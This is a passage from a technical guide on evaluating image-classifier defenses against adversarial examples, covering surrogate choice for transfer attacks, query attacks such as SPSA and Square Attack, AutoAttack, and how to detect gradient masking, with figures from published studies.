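A surrogate needs usable gradients, so that a gradient attack on it finds adversarial examples. It also has to make errors similar to the defended model's, so that those examples transfer. These requirements can conflict. An exact copy of a distilled network misclassifies the same images as the original but is useless as a surrogate for FGSM, because its gradients vanish too. An undistilled network's errors are less similar to the original's, but an attack can follow its gradients.

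The errors have to be similar for changes as large as the budget, not just for very small ones. Researchers often compare two models by the cosine similarity of their loss gradients. *Shared Vulnerabilities* uses a coarser version, which labels each pixel value as positively sensitive, negatively sensitive or insensitive and then compares the labels. Neither measure works well for choosing a surrogate for a model with masked gradients, because both rely on those gradients. For defenses that clean up the image before classifying it, the same study has a method that requires no gradients. It adds random noise to the image and records which parts of the cleaned image change.

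Carlini and colleagues advise starting with a surrogate that is as similar to the defended model as possible and trained on the same data. If the defense adds layers to a baseline model, they suggest using the baseline, because gradient attacks can reliably produce high-confidence adversarial examples on it. The surrogate should therefore resemble the defended model in everything except the part that masks the gradients. Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying a PGD-trained model and crafting perturbations that fool several surrogates at once.

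### The same network without the defense

If the defense is a separate step, such as JPEG compression, the evaluator can remove it and keep the classifier's weights. If the defense is a training method, the evaluator has to train the same architecture normally on the same data.

This surrogate is most informative when the defense hides the gradients but barely changes which perturbations work. Distillation is close to this case. The surrogate is much less informative when the defense also makes the model more robust. *Shared Vulnerabilities* ran PGD at 4/255 on two ResNet-50 ImageNet networks, one undefended and one adversarially trained. Adversarial images made on the undefended network fooled the adversarially trained one only 0.4% of the time, while PGD on the latter's own gradients succeeded on 32.2% of images. Even if masking had reduced the white-box success rate from 32.2% to 1%, the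 transfer attack would still have been weaker. The undefended network was also a poor surrogate for the guided denoiser.

### Architecture and random seed

The best evidence on architecture from small networks comes from Papernot and colleagues, who trained nine surrogates on the labels of one MNIST network. With FGSM at ε = 0.4, transfer success ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%. The surrogate with the target's architecture did best, and the next best reached 65.95%. Removing all the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, reduced transfer the most. The differences shrank at larger ε, where the eight surrogates with architectures unlike the target's levelled off between 72.24% and 80.21%. They describe the effect of architecture as limited.

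But some of this effect may be due to how well each surrogate learned the task. Papernot and colleagues saw no strong link between a surrogate's accuracy and its transfer success, because a traffic-sign surrogate with 60.12% accuracy did at least as well as two with 71.42%. Across their nine MNIST surrogates, however, the correlation between accuracy and transfer success is about 0.88. The surrogate that copied the target's architecture was also the most accurate, at 82.81%, so we can't tell from this experiment whether architecture or accuracy explains the effect.

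Using a surrogate of a similar type to the target can also help. Papernot and colleagues attacked a logistic regression digit classifier hosted by Amazon. After 800 queries, images made with a logistic regression surrogate fooled the classifier 96.19% of the time, compared with 87.44% for a neural network surrogate. After 6,400 queries, the two surrogates did about equally well, so matching the model type mainly reduced the number of queries needed.

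Retraining the defended model from another random seed preserves its architecture and robustness, but whether it also preserves the masking depends on the cause. Every copy of a thermometer-encoded network has the same flat steps, so retraining doesn't help. Catastrophic overfitting, however, can affect one training run and not the next. A run that didn't collapse has usable gradients and was trained with the same defense, which makes it close to an ideal surrogate. A copy saved before the collapse is also close to ideal, as is the running average of the weights if it stayed robust.

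Attacks made on surrogates that differ only in their random seed can fool the target on quite different images, as the 27% agreement reported earlier suggests, so it is worth training surrogates with two or three seeds. A different architecture is most useful when the evaluator suspects that part of the original architecture, such as an unusual layer, causes the masking.

### Adversarially trained surrogates

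Three recent studies seem to disagree about whether robust networks make good surrogates. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) found no consistent link between how robust a defended surrogate is and how well its images transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) argues that adversarial training makes a network a better surrogate. *Shared Vulnerabilities* reports that transfer is stronger between defenses of the same family than between robust and undefended networks.

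| | Fenaux and colleagues | Awad and colleagues | *Shared Vulnerabilities* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | Ten defended CIFAR-10 networks at different levels of robustness, plus a comparison of defended and undefended ones | Four small ImageNet networks, each with and without adversarial training | Four ImageNet architectures, each with and without adversarial training |
| Attacks | Nine methods | One momentum method | Mainly PGD |
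| Budget | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet | 16/255 | Mainly 4/255 |
| Images already misclassified | Counted, with the clean error rate given | Counted | Excluded |

Fenaux and colleagues ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under a white-box AutoAttack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used each pick to attack the other defended networks. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and its transfer success was between −0.5 and 0.5. This is weak evidence that a surrogate's robustness doesn't matter for transfer, because with only ten surrogates, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.86.

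Awad and colleagues compared surrogates trained with and without adversarial training. Adversarially trained targets averaged 13.16% accuracy on adversarial images from adversarially trained surrogates and 48.09% on those from ordinary surrogates. Most of the adversarially trained networks already misclassify between 31% and 44% of clean images, so their error rates under attack are not attack success rates. The comparison between surrogates is still fair because both figures are for the same targets.

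Fenaux and colleagues made the same comparison and also found that defended surrogates work better against defended models. Averaged over nine attacks, undefended surrogates raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 networks by 2.54 percentage points, while a defended surrogate of median robustness raised it by 9.00. With the best attack for each kind of surrogate, the increases were 4.61 points for undefended and 17.19 for defended. They conclude that earlier benchmarks, which used only undefended surrogates, underestimated transfer attacks on defended models by a factor of up to 3.73.

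The studies conflict on which surrogates work better against undefended targets. Fenaux and colleagues found undefended surrogates far better, raising the error on CIFAR-10 by 71.43 points compared with at most 22.23 for defended ones. Awad and colleagues found adversarially trained surrogates slightly better, reducing target accuracy to 26.58% compared with 32.88% for undefended ones.

The budget is a likely reason. Awad and colleagues trained their robust networks at 2/255 but attacked at 16/255, where a perturbation from a robust network may damage the visible content of the image. Figures from *Shared Vulnerabilities* fit this explanation. At 16/255, PGD images from a robust network called Swin-B fooled four undefended networks 78.5% of the time on average. At 4/255, images from a robust ResNet-50 fooled an undefended one only 5.6% of the time. (The architectures differ, so the budget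 may not explain the whole gap.)

The three studies support testing a defense with at least one adversarially trained surrogate whenever the defended model may be truly robust, but they don't support searching for the most robust surrogate.

Awad and colleagues attribute the better transfer to the features that robust networks use. They estimated how much each pixel in a picture of an ostrich contributed to a network's answer. The adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather textures and patches of background. Different robust networks may rely on the same body parts, so a perturbation that disrupts them can fool several networks. This evidence is suggestive at best because it comes from a small number of example images.

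A transfer attack may be much weaker than a working gradient attack, even with a well-matched surrogate. In *Shared Vulnerabilities*, PGD at 4/255 on four robust ImageNet networks succeeded on an average of 30.2% of images when it used the target's own gradients, and on 5.8% when it used another robust network's. At those rates, masking would have to remove about four-fifths of the gradient attack's successes before a typical transfer attack had a higher overall success rate.

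### Surrogates fitted to the defended model's outputs

An evaluator who can't remove the defense can train a surrogate to imitate it. Papernot and colleagues did this with top labels and Jacobian-based augmentation. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, used the defended model's logits, which contain more information. They made several copies of each image they wanted to attack, added a different amount of random noise to each copy, and trained the surrogate to minimize

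$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(Z_j(x_i+r_i)-S_j(x_i+r_i)\right)^2$$

Here Z and S are the logits of the defended model and the surrogate, rᵢ is the noise added to image i, N is the number of noisy images and K is the number of classes. Training on noisy images teaches the surrogate to match the defended model's response to finite changes, which attacks need in order to transfer. In a test on 100 MNIST images, the perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 1.57 when the surrogate trained on noisy copies and 3.10 when it trained on clean ones, compared with 1.25 for a white-box attack.

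Hashemi and colleagues fit their surrogate to logits rather than probabilities because rounding can hide the effect of a small amount of noise on the probabilities. A surrogate that matches a distilled network's logits may inherit its vanishing gradients, but Hashemi and colleagues attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which avoids this problem.

In a test of the method on a thermometer-encoded CIFAR-10 network that was also adversarially trained, images from four surrogates fooled the network in all 100 cases, with an average perturbation length of 2.79. For comparison, FGSM on a surrogate fitted to top labels succeeded on 1% of images at 8/255 and 69% at 64/255. An evaluator who ran only that attack at 8/255 would have seen no sign of gradient masking, although this defense is known to mask gradients.

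The two results aren't directly comparable. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 has a Euclidean length of at most 1.74, so the average successful perturbation in the first attack exceeded the 8/255 budget. That attack also queried the defended model after every step, up to 1,800 times per image, and kept the smallest perturbation that worked, so it is partly a query attack. To use it in a comparison at a fixed ε, the evaluator would have to add a projection step and report the number of queries.

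Imitation works less well when the defense makes different inputs look alike. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that a generative model can produce, which removes most of the added noise, so the logits vary little between noisy copies of an image. Attacks using the fitted surrogates succeeded on 12 of 15 MNIST images. Hashemi and colleagues then trained an ordinary network on noisy images with their true labels, without querying the defense during training, and attacks using that network succeeded on all 100 images they tried. A fitted surrogate is worth adding when the defense can't be removed, but it can reproduce the flatness that the evaluator is trying to avoid.

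### Ensembles

A perturbation that fools several surrogates is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. Hashemi and colleagues also tested an ensemble attack that averages the surrogates' probabilities before taking the logarithm. Their version aims for a chosen wrong class. An untargeted version would maximize

$$-\log\left(\sum_{k}\alpha_k\, p_k(y \mid x')\right)$$

where pₖ(y | x′) is the probability that surrogate k gives the true class, and the weights αₖ add up to 1. Suppose two equally weighted surrogates give the true class probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. The average is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Averaging the two separate losses would give 1.97, which looks like good progress even though one surrogate is still confidently right.

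Surrogates that all differ from the defended model in the same way may not help much. Hashemi and colleagues attacked the thermometer-encoded network with an ensemble of four undefended networks of different architectures. At best, the attack succeeded on 39% of images, with an average perturbation length of 7.47. The defended network had been adversarially trained, but none of the four surrogates had. Adding an adversarially trained network would probably have helped more than adding a fifth undefended one.

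The evaluator should also run each surrogate separately, because a weak member can pull the joint perturbation in an unhelpful direction.

### Crafting the perturbations

An attack meant to transfer should keep going after it fools the surrogate, using the rest of its budget to make the surrogate more confident in the wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner's attack has no fixed budget, but its parameter κ similarly controls how confident the surrogate must be in the wrong answer. The attack in *Shared Vulnerabilities* takes a fixed number of steps and returns the image with the highest loss. Cross-entropy is adequate for most surrogates, but a loss based on logit differences is safer for very confident ones.

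More steps always give a direct attack more chances, but they can also fit the perturbation too closely to the surrogate. Momentum is a common remedy. It adds up gradients from earlier steps, so that a direction which keeps recurring counts for more than one that appears once:

$$g^{t+1} = \mu\, g^{t} + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta_s, x^t, y)}{\left\|\nabla_x L(\theta_s, x^t, y)\right\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g^{t+1})\right)$$

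Here θₛ stands for the surrogate's weights. Dividing by the sum of the absolute slopes gives every gradient the same overall size. A common choice is μ = 1, which gives old gradients as much weight as new ones.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, describe several other methods, most of which evaluators can combine with momentum.

| Method | What it does at each step |
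|---|---|
| Variance tuning | Adjusts the gradient using gradients from points near the previous image |
| Input diversity | Randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient |
| Translation invariance | Blurs the gradient, which approximates averaging over shifted images |
| Scale invariance | Averages gradients over darker copies of the image |
| Admix | Mixes in a small part of an image from another class |

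Another group of methods looks for an image whose whole neighborhood has a high loss, because a small difference between models is then less likely to undo the attack. Zhang and colleagues warn that this search can settle on a small flat area surrounded by steep changes.

How well these methods work depends on the surrogate and the target. In *Shared Vulnerabilities*, PGD images from an undefended ResNet-50 fooled three other undefended networks 2.8% of the time at 4/255, and OPS, which transforms the input, raised this to 14.3%. Between adversarially trained networks, OPS barely helped (5.9%, compared with 5.8% for PGD). Fenaux and colleagues got their largest increase on defended CIFAR-10 networks from VNI-FGSM, which combines momentum with variance tuning. It added 17.19 points to the error, compared with 10.12 for OPS with the same surrogate.

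Awad and colleagues used a method that averages gradients over 20 versions of the image, from nearly black to full brightness, and multiplies the average by the pixel's value. It took about seven times as long as 20-step PGD. It is also unsuitable for MNIST, because the product is zero for black pixels at every step, so they never change.

A reasonable default is to run plain PGD, PGD with momentum and input diversity, and VNI-FGSM on each surrogate. Comparing images saved after 10, 40 and 100 steps shows whether extra steps help or hurt transfer. If the surrogate is randomized, each step should average gradients over several draws. *Shared Vulnerabilities* raised success against JPEG from 67.4% to 82.2% by averaging five draws instead of using one, and ten draws raised it only to 84.8%.

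### Testing the surrogate first

Before attacking the defended model, the evaluator should test the adversarial images made on the surrogate against an undefended network with different weights from the surrogate's. This network should misclassify them much more often than it misclassifies images with random noise of the same size. If it doesn't, the surrogate or the attack code is too weak, and a failed attack on the defended model would be uninformative.

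An adversarially trained surrogate is better tested on an independently trained PGD network, one on which white-box attacks beat black-box attacks, than on an undefended network. A test on an undefended network might wrongly rule it out. The defended surrogates of Fenaux and colleagues did poorly on undefended networks but better than undefended surrogates on defended ones.

Neither test shows that the transfer attack can expose masking. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying new attacks on models that are known to be broken, and an evaluator can test surrogates the same way. The evaluator can distill a copy of the undefended network at temperature T = 100 and check that the transfer attack beats FGSM on it. This takes two extra training runs, but it tests the whole procedure on a model whose gradients are known to vanish.

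### A minimum set

Four attacks cover the most likely cases:

1. **The defended network without its defense.** It is cheap, and it isolates masking that the defense adds.
2. **A version that keeps the effect of the defense but has usable gradients.** For preprocessing, this means a smooth step that removes similar details. For a training method, it means another run or an earlier copy.
3. **A PGD-trained network, with the same architecture and budget if possible.** It covers the case in which the defense adds real robustness.
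4. **A joint attack on the surrogates that passed their tests.** It reduces the dependence on any one of them.

A fitted surrogate can replace the second one if the evaluator can't build it.

Suppose the defense compresses images with JPEG at 20% quality, passes them to an ordinary ResNet-50, and is claimed to be robust at 4/255. *Shared Vulnerabilities* tested several suitable surrogates, all with the same ResNet-50 weights as the target. The table gives the percentage of images that fooled each target. DiffPure is a stronger defense that adds noise to the image and removes it with a generative model. DDIM, used here as a surrogate, does much the same in only three denoising steps.

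| Surrogate | ResNet-50 alone | With JPEG | With DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 100.0 | 19.4 | 6.0 |
| With an averaging filter | 51.4 | 35.8 | 7.4 |
| With noise and a blur | 72.4 | 39.4 | 7.8 |
| With DDIM | 87.6 | 82.2 | 63.6 |

The first surrogate is the obvious choice, but compression removes much of the fine detail in its perturbations. Its 19.4% success rate may overstate how well the attack works, because JPEG alone makes the classifier wrong on 10.6% of the images it otherwise gets right, and the success rates may include these. The blur doubles the success rate, since perturbations that survive blurring are more likely to survive compression, and DDIM doubles it again.

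The evaluator should therefore run the bare ResNet-50 and the DDIM version, and include the blurred version because it adds little work. Attacks made on each of the three fool the bare ResNet-50 on at least 72.4% of images, so all three pass the first test. For the bare ResNet-50, however, this is a white-box attack, so passing shows only that the code works. The PGD-trained network is a low priority here because the classifier behind the JPEG step was not adversarially trained.

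Results from any of the first three surrogates would have suggested that DiffPure works. The evaluator needs a surrogate that removes about as much detail as the defense does, and a weak filter removes too little.

These surrogates contain the target's classifier, so the attacks are not strictly black-box, but an evaluator who has the weights can still use them. The figures in *Shared Vulnerabilities* help in choosing a surrogate, but they don't establish that surrogate attacks beat white-box attacks, because the paper didn't run a gradient attack through the JPEG step itself.

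## Choosing query attacks and setting their budgets

When a transfer attack fails, the cause may be the surrogate. A query attack rules out that cause because it searches on the defended model itself, including any preprocessing. It can still fail if it has too few queries or if the loss surface is hard to search even without gradients.

### SPSA

SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, estimates a gradient by moving every pixel value at once. It draws n random vectors v₁, …, vₙ, whose elements are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and computes

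$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{L(x+h v_i)-L(x-h v_i)}{2h}\,v_i$$

Each direction takes two queries, however many pixels the image has. If the loss is linear in the pixel values, the fraction equals the sum of all the slopes, each with a random sign. Multiplying the fraction by the vector's element for one pixel value restores the correct sign of that value's slope. The other slopes still have random signs, so they cancel out over many directions.

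The noise cancels slowly as n grows. For a CIFAR-10 image whose 3,072 slopes all have the same size, the noise in each estimated slope is about 55/√n times the slope itself. SPSA gets the sign right for about 61% of the slopes with n = 256 and about 95% with n = 8,192.

Uesato and colleagues used h = 0.01 and 8,192 directions per step, for up to 100 steps. An attack that runs all 100 steps uses about 1.6 million queries on one image, though many attacks finished in fewer than ten steps. Their loss was the margin, the true class's logit minus the highest other logit.

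As in the one-pixel example, a large enough h lets SPSA measure the loss outside a narrow dip. On average, its estimate for a pixel value compares the loss at points where that value is h higher with the loss at points where it is h lower, while every other value also moves up or down by h. For a CIFAR-10 image with h = 0.01, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, each of these points is a Euclidean distance of 0.55 from the image.

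SPSA broke JPEG compression and PixelDefend, whose gradients vanish over a long chain of computation. It worked because the outputs of both defenses still respond to finite changes in the input. For the defense that randomly resizes and pads images, Uesato and colleagues averaged gradients over random draws of the resizing and padding instead of using SPSA, which reduced accuracy from 36% to 1%.

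### Square Attack

Square Attack doesn't estimate a gradient at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, based it on random search, which proposes random changes and keeps those that help. The version for the ℓ∞ norm works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each color channel of each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a random square. For each color channel, set the whole square to its original values plus ε or minus ε.
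3. Clip the pixels to the valid range, query the model, and keep the change only if it reduces the margin.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the label is wrong or the queries run out.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. At first they cover 5% of the image. In a run of 10,000 queries, their area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. On an image 224 pixels wide, the side of the square falls from 50 pixels to 3.

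Square Attack changes square blocks of pixels, which works well against convolutional networks because their filters combine neighboring pixels. On an undefended ImageNet network with ε = 0.05, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares and 339 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels. On VGG-16, the median was one query, so the stripes the attack starts with often fooled the network without further changes.

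The attack only checks whether one loss is lower than another, so it doesn't matter how steep or jagged the loss surface is between the two points, but the scores do need to change. It also shifts nearly every pixel value by the full ε, so it can miss adversarial examples that exist only at smaller distances. Running it again with a smaller ε can find some of these, and any success still counts at the original budget.

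### The Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2018, needs only the top label. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves towards the original image while keeping the label wrong. Let x be the original, x̃ the current image and d the distance between them. Each step proposes

$$x' = x + d\,\frac{\tilde x+\eta-x}{\|\tilde x+\eta-x\|_2}, \qquad x'' = x' + \gamma\,(x-x')$$

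The random vector η is short compared with d. The first formula moves the image sideways while keeping its distance from x the same, and the second moves it a fraction γ of the way towards x. The attack queries the model with x″ and keeps x″ if the label is still wrong. Repeating this makes the image follow the decision boundary towards the nearest point it can reach.

The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. When roughly half of the sideways steps produce inputs that are still misclassified, the boundary is nearly flat at that scale and the step size is about right. If fewer do, the attack takes shorter steps.

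Each query reveals only whether the label is wrong, so the attack needs many more queries than one that uses scores. The attack minimizes Euclidean distance, so its final image may exceed an ℓ∞ budget at a few pixels. The evaluator should clip those pixels to the budget and classify the image again, or use a version of the attack designed for the ℓ∞ norm.

### Which masking defeats which attack

| Attack | Can cope with | Can fail when |
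|---|---|---|
| SPSA | Steps without derivatives, vanishing gradients, narrow dips | Scores stay constant over a distance h; the loss has many separate peaks; random outputs hide the differences |
| Square Attack | The same, and often many separate peaks | Scores stay constant, so no change looks better; random outputs make bad changes look good |
| Boundary Attack | Constant or hidden scores | Labels are random; the nearest adversarial examples lie in a small region cut off from the starting point |

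Randomness in a defense is a problem for all three attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* adapted Square Attack to randomized defenses by averaging the loss over 20 runs of the model for every proposal. One CIFAR-10 defense kept 78.61% accuracy under this attack but 48.81% under a gradient attack that averaged 20 gradients per step.

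### Logit pairing

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed training a network to give similar logits to pairs of images. Their main version pairs each clean image with an adversarial copy. It raised accuracy under white-box PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also proposed two methods that take less compute and need no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing pairs clean images with each other, and logit squeezing keeps all the logits small.

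Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) found in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that the methods that need less computation mostly make adversarial examples harder to find. Andriushchenko and colleagues later ran Square Attack on the same networks. The table gives accuracy in percent on MNIST at ε = 0.3, with a PGD-trained network for comparison.

| Attack | Clean logit pairing | Logit squeezing | PGD-trained |
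|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 steps of 0.01 | 62.4 | 70.6 | 95.2 |
| SPSA, 200 steps | 44.8 | 54.1 | 92.9 |
| PGD, 200 steps of about 0.2 | 29.1 | 39.0 | 92.7 |
| The same PGD, best of 10,000 starts | 4.1 | 5.0 | 88.0 |
| Square Attack, one run of 20,000 queries | 6.1 | 2.6 | not tested |

SPSA beat the default PGD on all three networks, so part of its lead comes from poor PGD settings. But the lead was only 2.3 points on the PGD-trained network, compared with more than 16 on the other two.

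Tuning PGD's step size and number of steps restored the normal order, with PGD stronger than SPSA. An evaluator who then compared one run of each would see no reversal, although the measured accuracies were still at least 25 and 34 points too high. Square Attack revealed nearly all of this overestimate with 20,000 queries per image, while PGD with 10,000 starts of 200 steps needs up to two million gradients.

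The loss surfaces of these networks have many separate peaks. SPSA climbs the nearest one, much as PGD does, while Square Attack's early patches are large enough to jump between them. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a similarly bumpy loss surface, with small gradients near the starting image, in a network trained with adversarial logit pairing, the main version of the method. On MNIST, however, this version was much more robust than those that need less computation. Without any other adversarial training, it kept 88.9% accuracy against PGD with 10,000 starts.

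Some query attacks would not have exposed the masking. SignHunter, which searches over patterns of plus and minus signs, left the clean-pairing network with 62.1% accuracy, about the same as the default PGD. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, Square Attack left the logit-squeezing network with 7.2% accuracy, so it did not beat one run of tuned PGD, which left 7.0%.

The results can also depend on the norm. Andriushchenko and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of 2.5 to attack Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which was trained on ℓ∞ perturbations. PGD with 100 starts reduced accuracy to 36.0%, and a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. SignHunter tries only perturbations that change every pixel value by the same amount. It left accuracy at 94.9%, so an evaluator who had chosen it would have seen no sign of masking.

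### AutoAttack and its warning

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order:

1. APGD-CE, a version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes, with the cross-entropy loss and one start.
2. The same method with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also aimed at nine classes.
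4. Square Attack, with one run of 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack's standard version runs Square Attack only on images that survived the three gradient attacks, so any further drop in accuracy comes from images those attacks missed. If accuracy does drop, the program warns that its estimate may be unreliable and suggests more queries and restarts or an attack designed for the defense. The project's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, dates AutoAttack's automatic checks to September 2021.

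One clear example from the original evaluation is a CIFAR-10 defense with discontinuous activation functions. FAB didn't reduce its accuracy at all. The best gradient attack reduced it to 32.34%, Square Attack alone to 20.44%, and all four attacks together to 18.50%.

Square Attack beat APGD-CE on five of the 25 other CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, but it didn't beat the best gradient attack on any of them. One of those five had 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE, 35.82% under Square Attack and 0% under the second attack in the list. AutoAttack wouldn't show its warning for that network, because its other gradient attacks had already found the adversarial examples that APGD-CE missed. An evaluator who wants to know whether an ordinary PGD result was inflated has to run the attacks separately.

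A black-box attack can also beat white-box attacks on a network that is robust. Square Attack was the strongest attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks. One of them has a proof guaranteeing at least 93.32% robust accuracy. The best gradient attack reduced that network's accuracy to 94.88% and Square Attack reduced it to 93.97%, so the gradient attack's estimate of robust accuracy was at most 1.56 points too high.

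*Less is more* reports that shorter versions of AutoAttack often did about as well as the full sequence on four robust models. This supports using a shorter version to save time on models with usable gradients, but it doesn't justify dropping Square Attack from a test for masking. The version of AutoAttack for randomized defenses leaves out Square Attack. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) notes that this version's gradient attacks can fail when gradients are masked, and that the program's message suggesting this version is easy to miss.

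### Queries, restarts and convergence curves

A query attack with too small a budget can make a masked model look normal. Uesato and colleagues measured how the accuracy of an undefended ImageNet network fell as the attack used more directions per step, with a limit of 300 steps each time. ZOO, another query attack, estimates the slope with respect to one pixel value at a time.

| Directions per step | Accuracy under SPSA (%) | Accuracy under ZOO (%) |
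|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29 | 72 |
| 512 | 21 | 69 |
| 2,048 | 2 | 43 |
| 8,192 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose a masked network responded to SPSA in the same way, and PGD left it with 20% accuracy. PGD would look like the stronger attack if SPSA used 256 or 512 directions, but with 2,048 directions, SPSA would leave accuracy 18 points lower than PGD did.

Something like this probably happened in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, which ran SPSA with 256 directions and 15 steps, a budget less than 1/200 of the maximum that Uesato and colleagues allowed. The table gives percentage accuracy for some of its CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255.

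| Network | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, short training | 3.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained on FGSM images at 16/255 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained with clipped gradients | 54.0 | 11.5 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 39.0 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 39.0 |

SPSA easily showed that the FGSM-trained network's resistance to FGSM was misleading. It did much worse than PGD on the network trained with clipped gradients, even though AutoAttack reduced that network's accuracy to zero. The query budget was too small, since SPSA left even the undefended network with 12% accuracy.

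On the last two defenses, SPSA beat PGD by only half a point, a difference that could come from a single image. In AutoAttack's evaluation of the same defenses, Square Attack had 5,000 queries and beat APGD-CE by 4.5 points on Adversarial Interpolation and 5.3 on Feature Scatter. Those leads are large enough to raise suspicion of gradient masking, though much smaller than the amount by which APGD-CE overstated robustness.

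The evaluator should start with the undefended control and increase the number of queries until the attack fools it on nearly every image, then use at least as many queries on the defended model. Reasonable starting points are 2,048 directions and 100 steps for SPSA, and 5,000 queries for Square Attack. Images that survive both the gradient attack and the first query attack should get several more runs of 20,000 queries each.

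If the attack takes too long to run, it is better to reduce the number of images than the number of queries. A random sample of 100 images gives an accuracy estimate with a standard error of at most five percentage points, which the evaluator can report. Using too few queries makes accuracy look higher by an unknown amount.

A convergence curve of accuracy against the number of queries helps show whether the budget was large enough. If accuracy is still falling when the budget runs out, the black-box attack's failure to beat the white-box attack is only weak evidence against gradient masking. If doubling the queries no longer changes accuracy, the attack has probably found most of the adversarial examples it can, and trying another kind of attack is more useful than running the same one longer.

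Square Attack needs a separate run for each point on the curve because its patch sizes depend on the planned number of queries. After 5,000 queries, a run planned for 20,000 still uses patches with about eight times the area of those in a run planned for 5,000.

Restarts help when success depends on luck. If one run has a 10% chance of fooling the model on an image, ten independent runs have a 65% chance and 50 runs have a 99.5% chance. Restarts help less when a single run already finds nearly all the adversarial examples the attack can find. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, one run of 5,000 queries left accuracy at 88.56%, and 50 runs of 20,000 queries each left it at 88.25%.

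### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*. The network guessed a label, half the time at random, and training reinforced only correct guesses. Under PGD with a Euclidean budget of 7.0, a six-layer CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy, compared with 5.00% for one trained conventionally.

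The transfer results show a large reversal. The table gives percent accuracy from the paper's transfer experiment, whose direct results differ slightly from the headline figures.

| Network under attack | Its own gradients | Images from the conventional network | Images from a conventional network with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 48.84 | 8.29 | 7.92 |
| Reinforcement learning with adversarial training | 46.91 | 30.88 | 22.56 |

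Zou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. They recommend adding adversarial training, but the version with adversarial training also shows a reversal, of 24 points.

Their other experiments show that the direct figures overstate robust accuracy even more. PGD using only the signs of the gradient, with a budget of 16/255, reduced accuracy to 4.18% without adversarial training and 8.49% with it. A perturbation of that size has a Euclidean length of at most 3.48, about half the budget of 7.0. True robust accuracy at 7.0 is therefore at most 4.18% and 8.49%, although the Euclidean attack left accuracy at 55.77% and 48.63%.

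PGD succeeded using only the signs of these gradients, so they are useful, and the problem may be the Euclidean attack itself. That attack also left an undefended ResNet-18 with 46.08% accuracy. Zou and colleagues attribute this to smoother features in deeper networks, but the budget is about 20 times the average perturbation that Carlini and Wagner needed on their undefended CIFAR-10 network. The attack's steps may be too short when gradients are very small, because some programs limit how much they scale up small gradients.

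The query results don't show whether reinforcement learning causes masking. The paper lists 11.96% accuracy under Square Attack for the network trained by reinforcement learning and 11.6% for the conventional one, and treats these as results for Square Attack alone. But accuracy never rises from one AutoAttack column to the next, and it is identical for the second and third attacks, so each figure is probably the accuracy left after that attack and all the earlier ones. If so, Square Attack lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on the network trained by reinforcement learning and by 2.0 on the conventional one. These drops would be enough to question the gradient attacks on both networks, but they don't point to reinforcement learning as the cause. The paper also doesn't state AutoAttack's norm, so these figures can't be compared with the PGD results. A separate run of Square Attack with the Euclidean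 budget of 7.0 would allow a fair comparison.

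## Finding the cause and repairing the gradient attack

When a black-box attack beats the gradient attack, the evaluator has a set of images that fool the model within the budget but that the gradient attack missed. Carlini and colleagues advise checking whether these images are related, then investigating why the attack missed them. For example, if they are the ones on which the model is most confident, the softmax has probably rounded the gradient to zero. If they look no different from the rest, the evaluator has to examine the loss around each one.

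### Starting from the adversarial images

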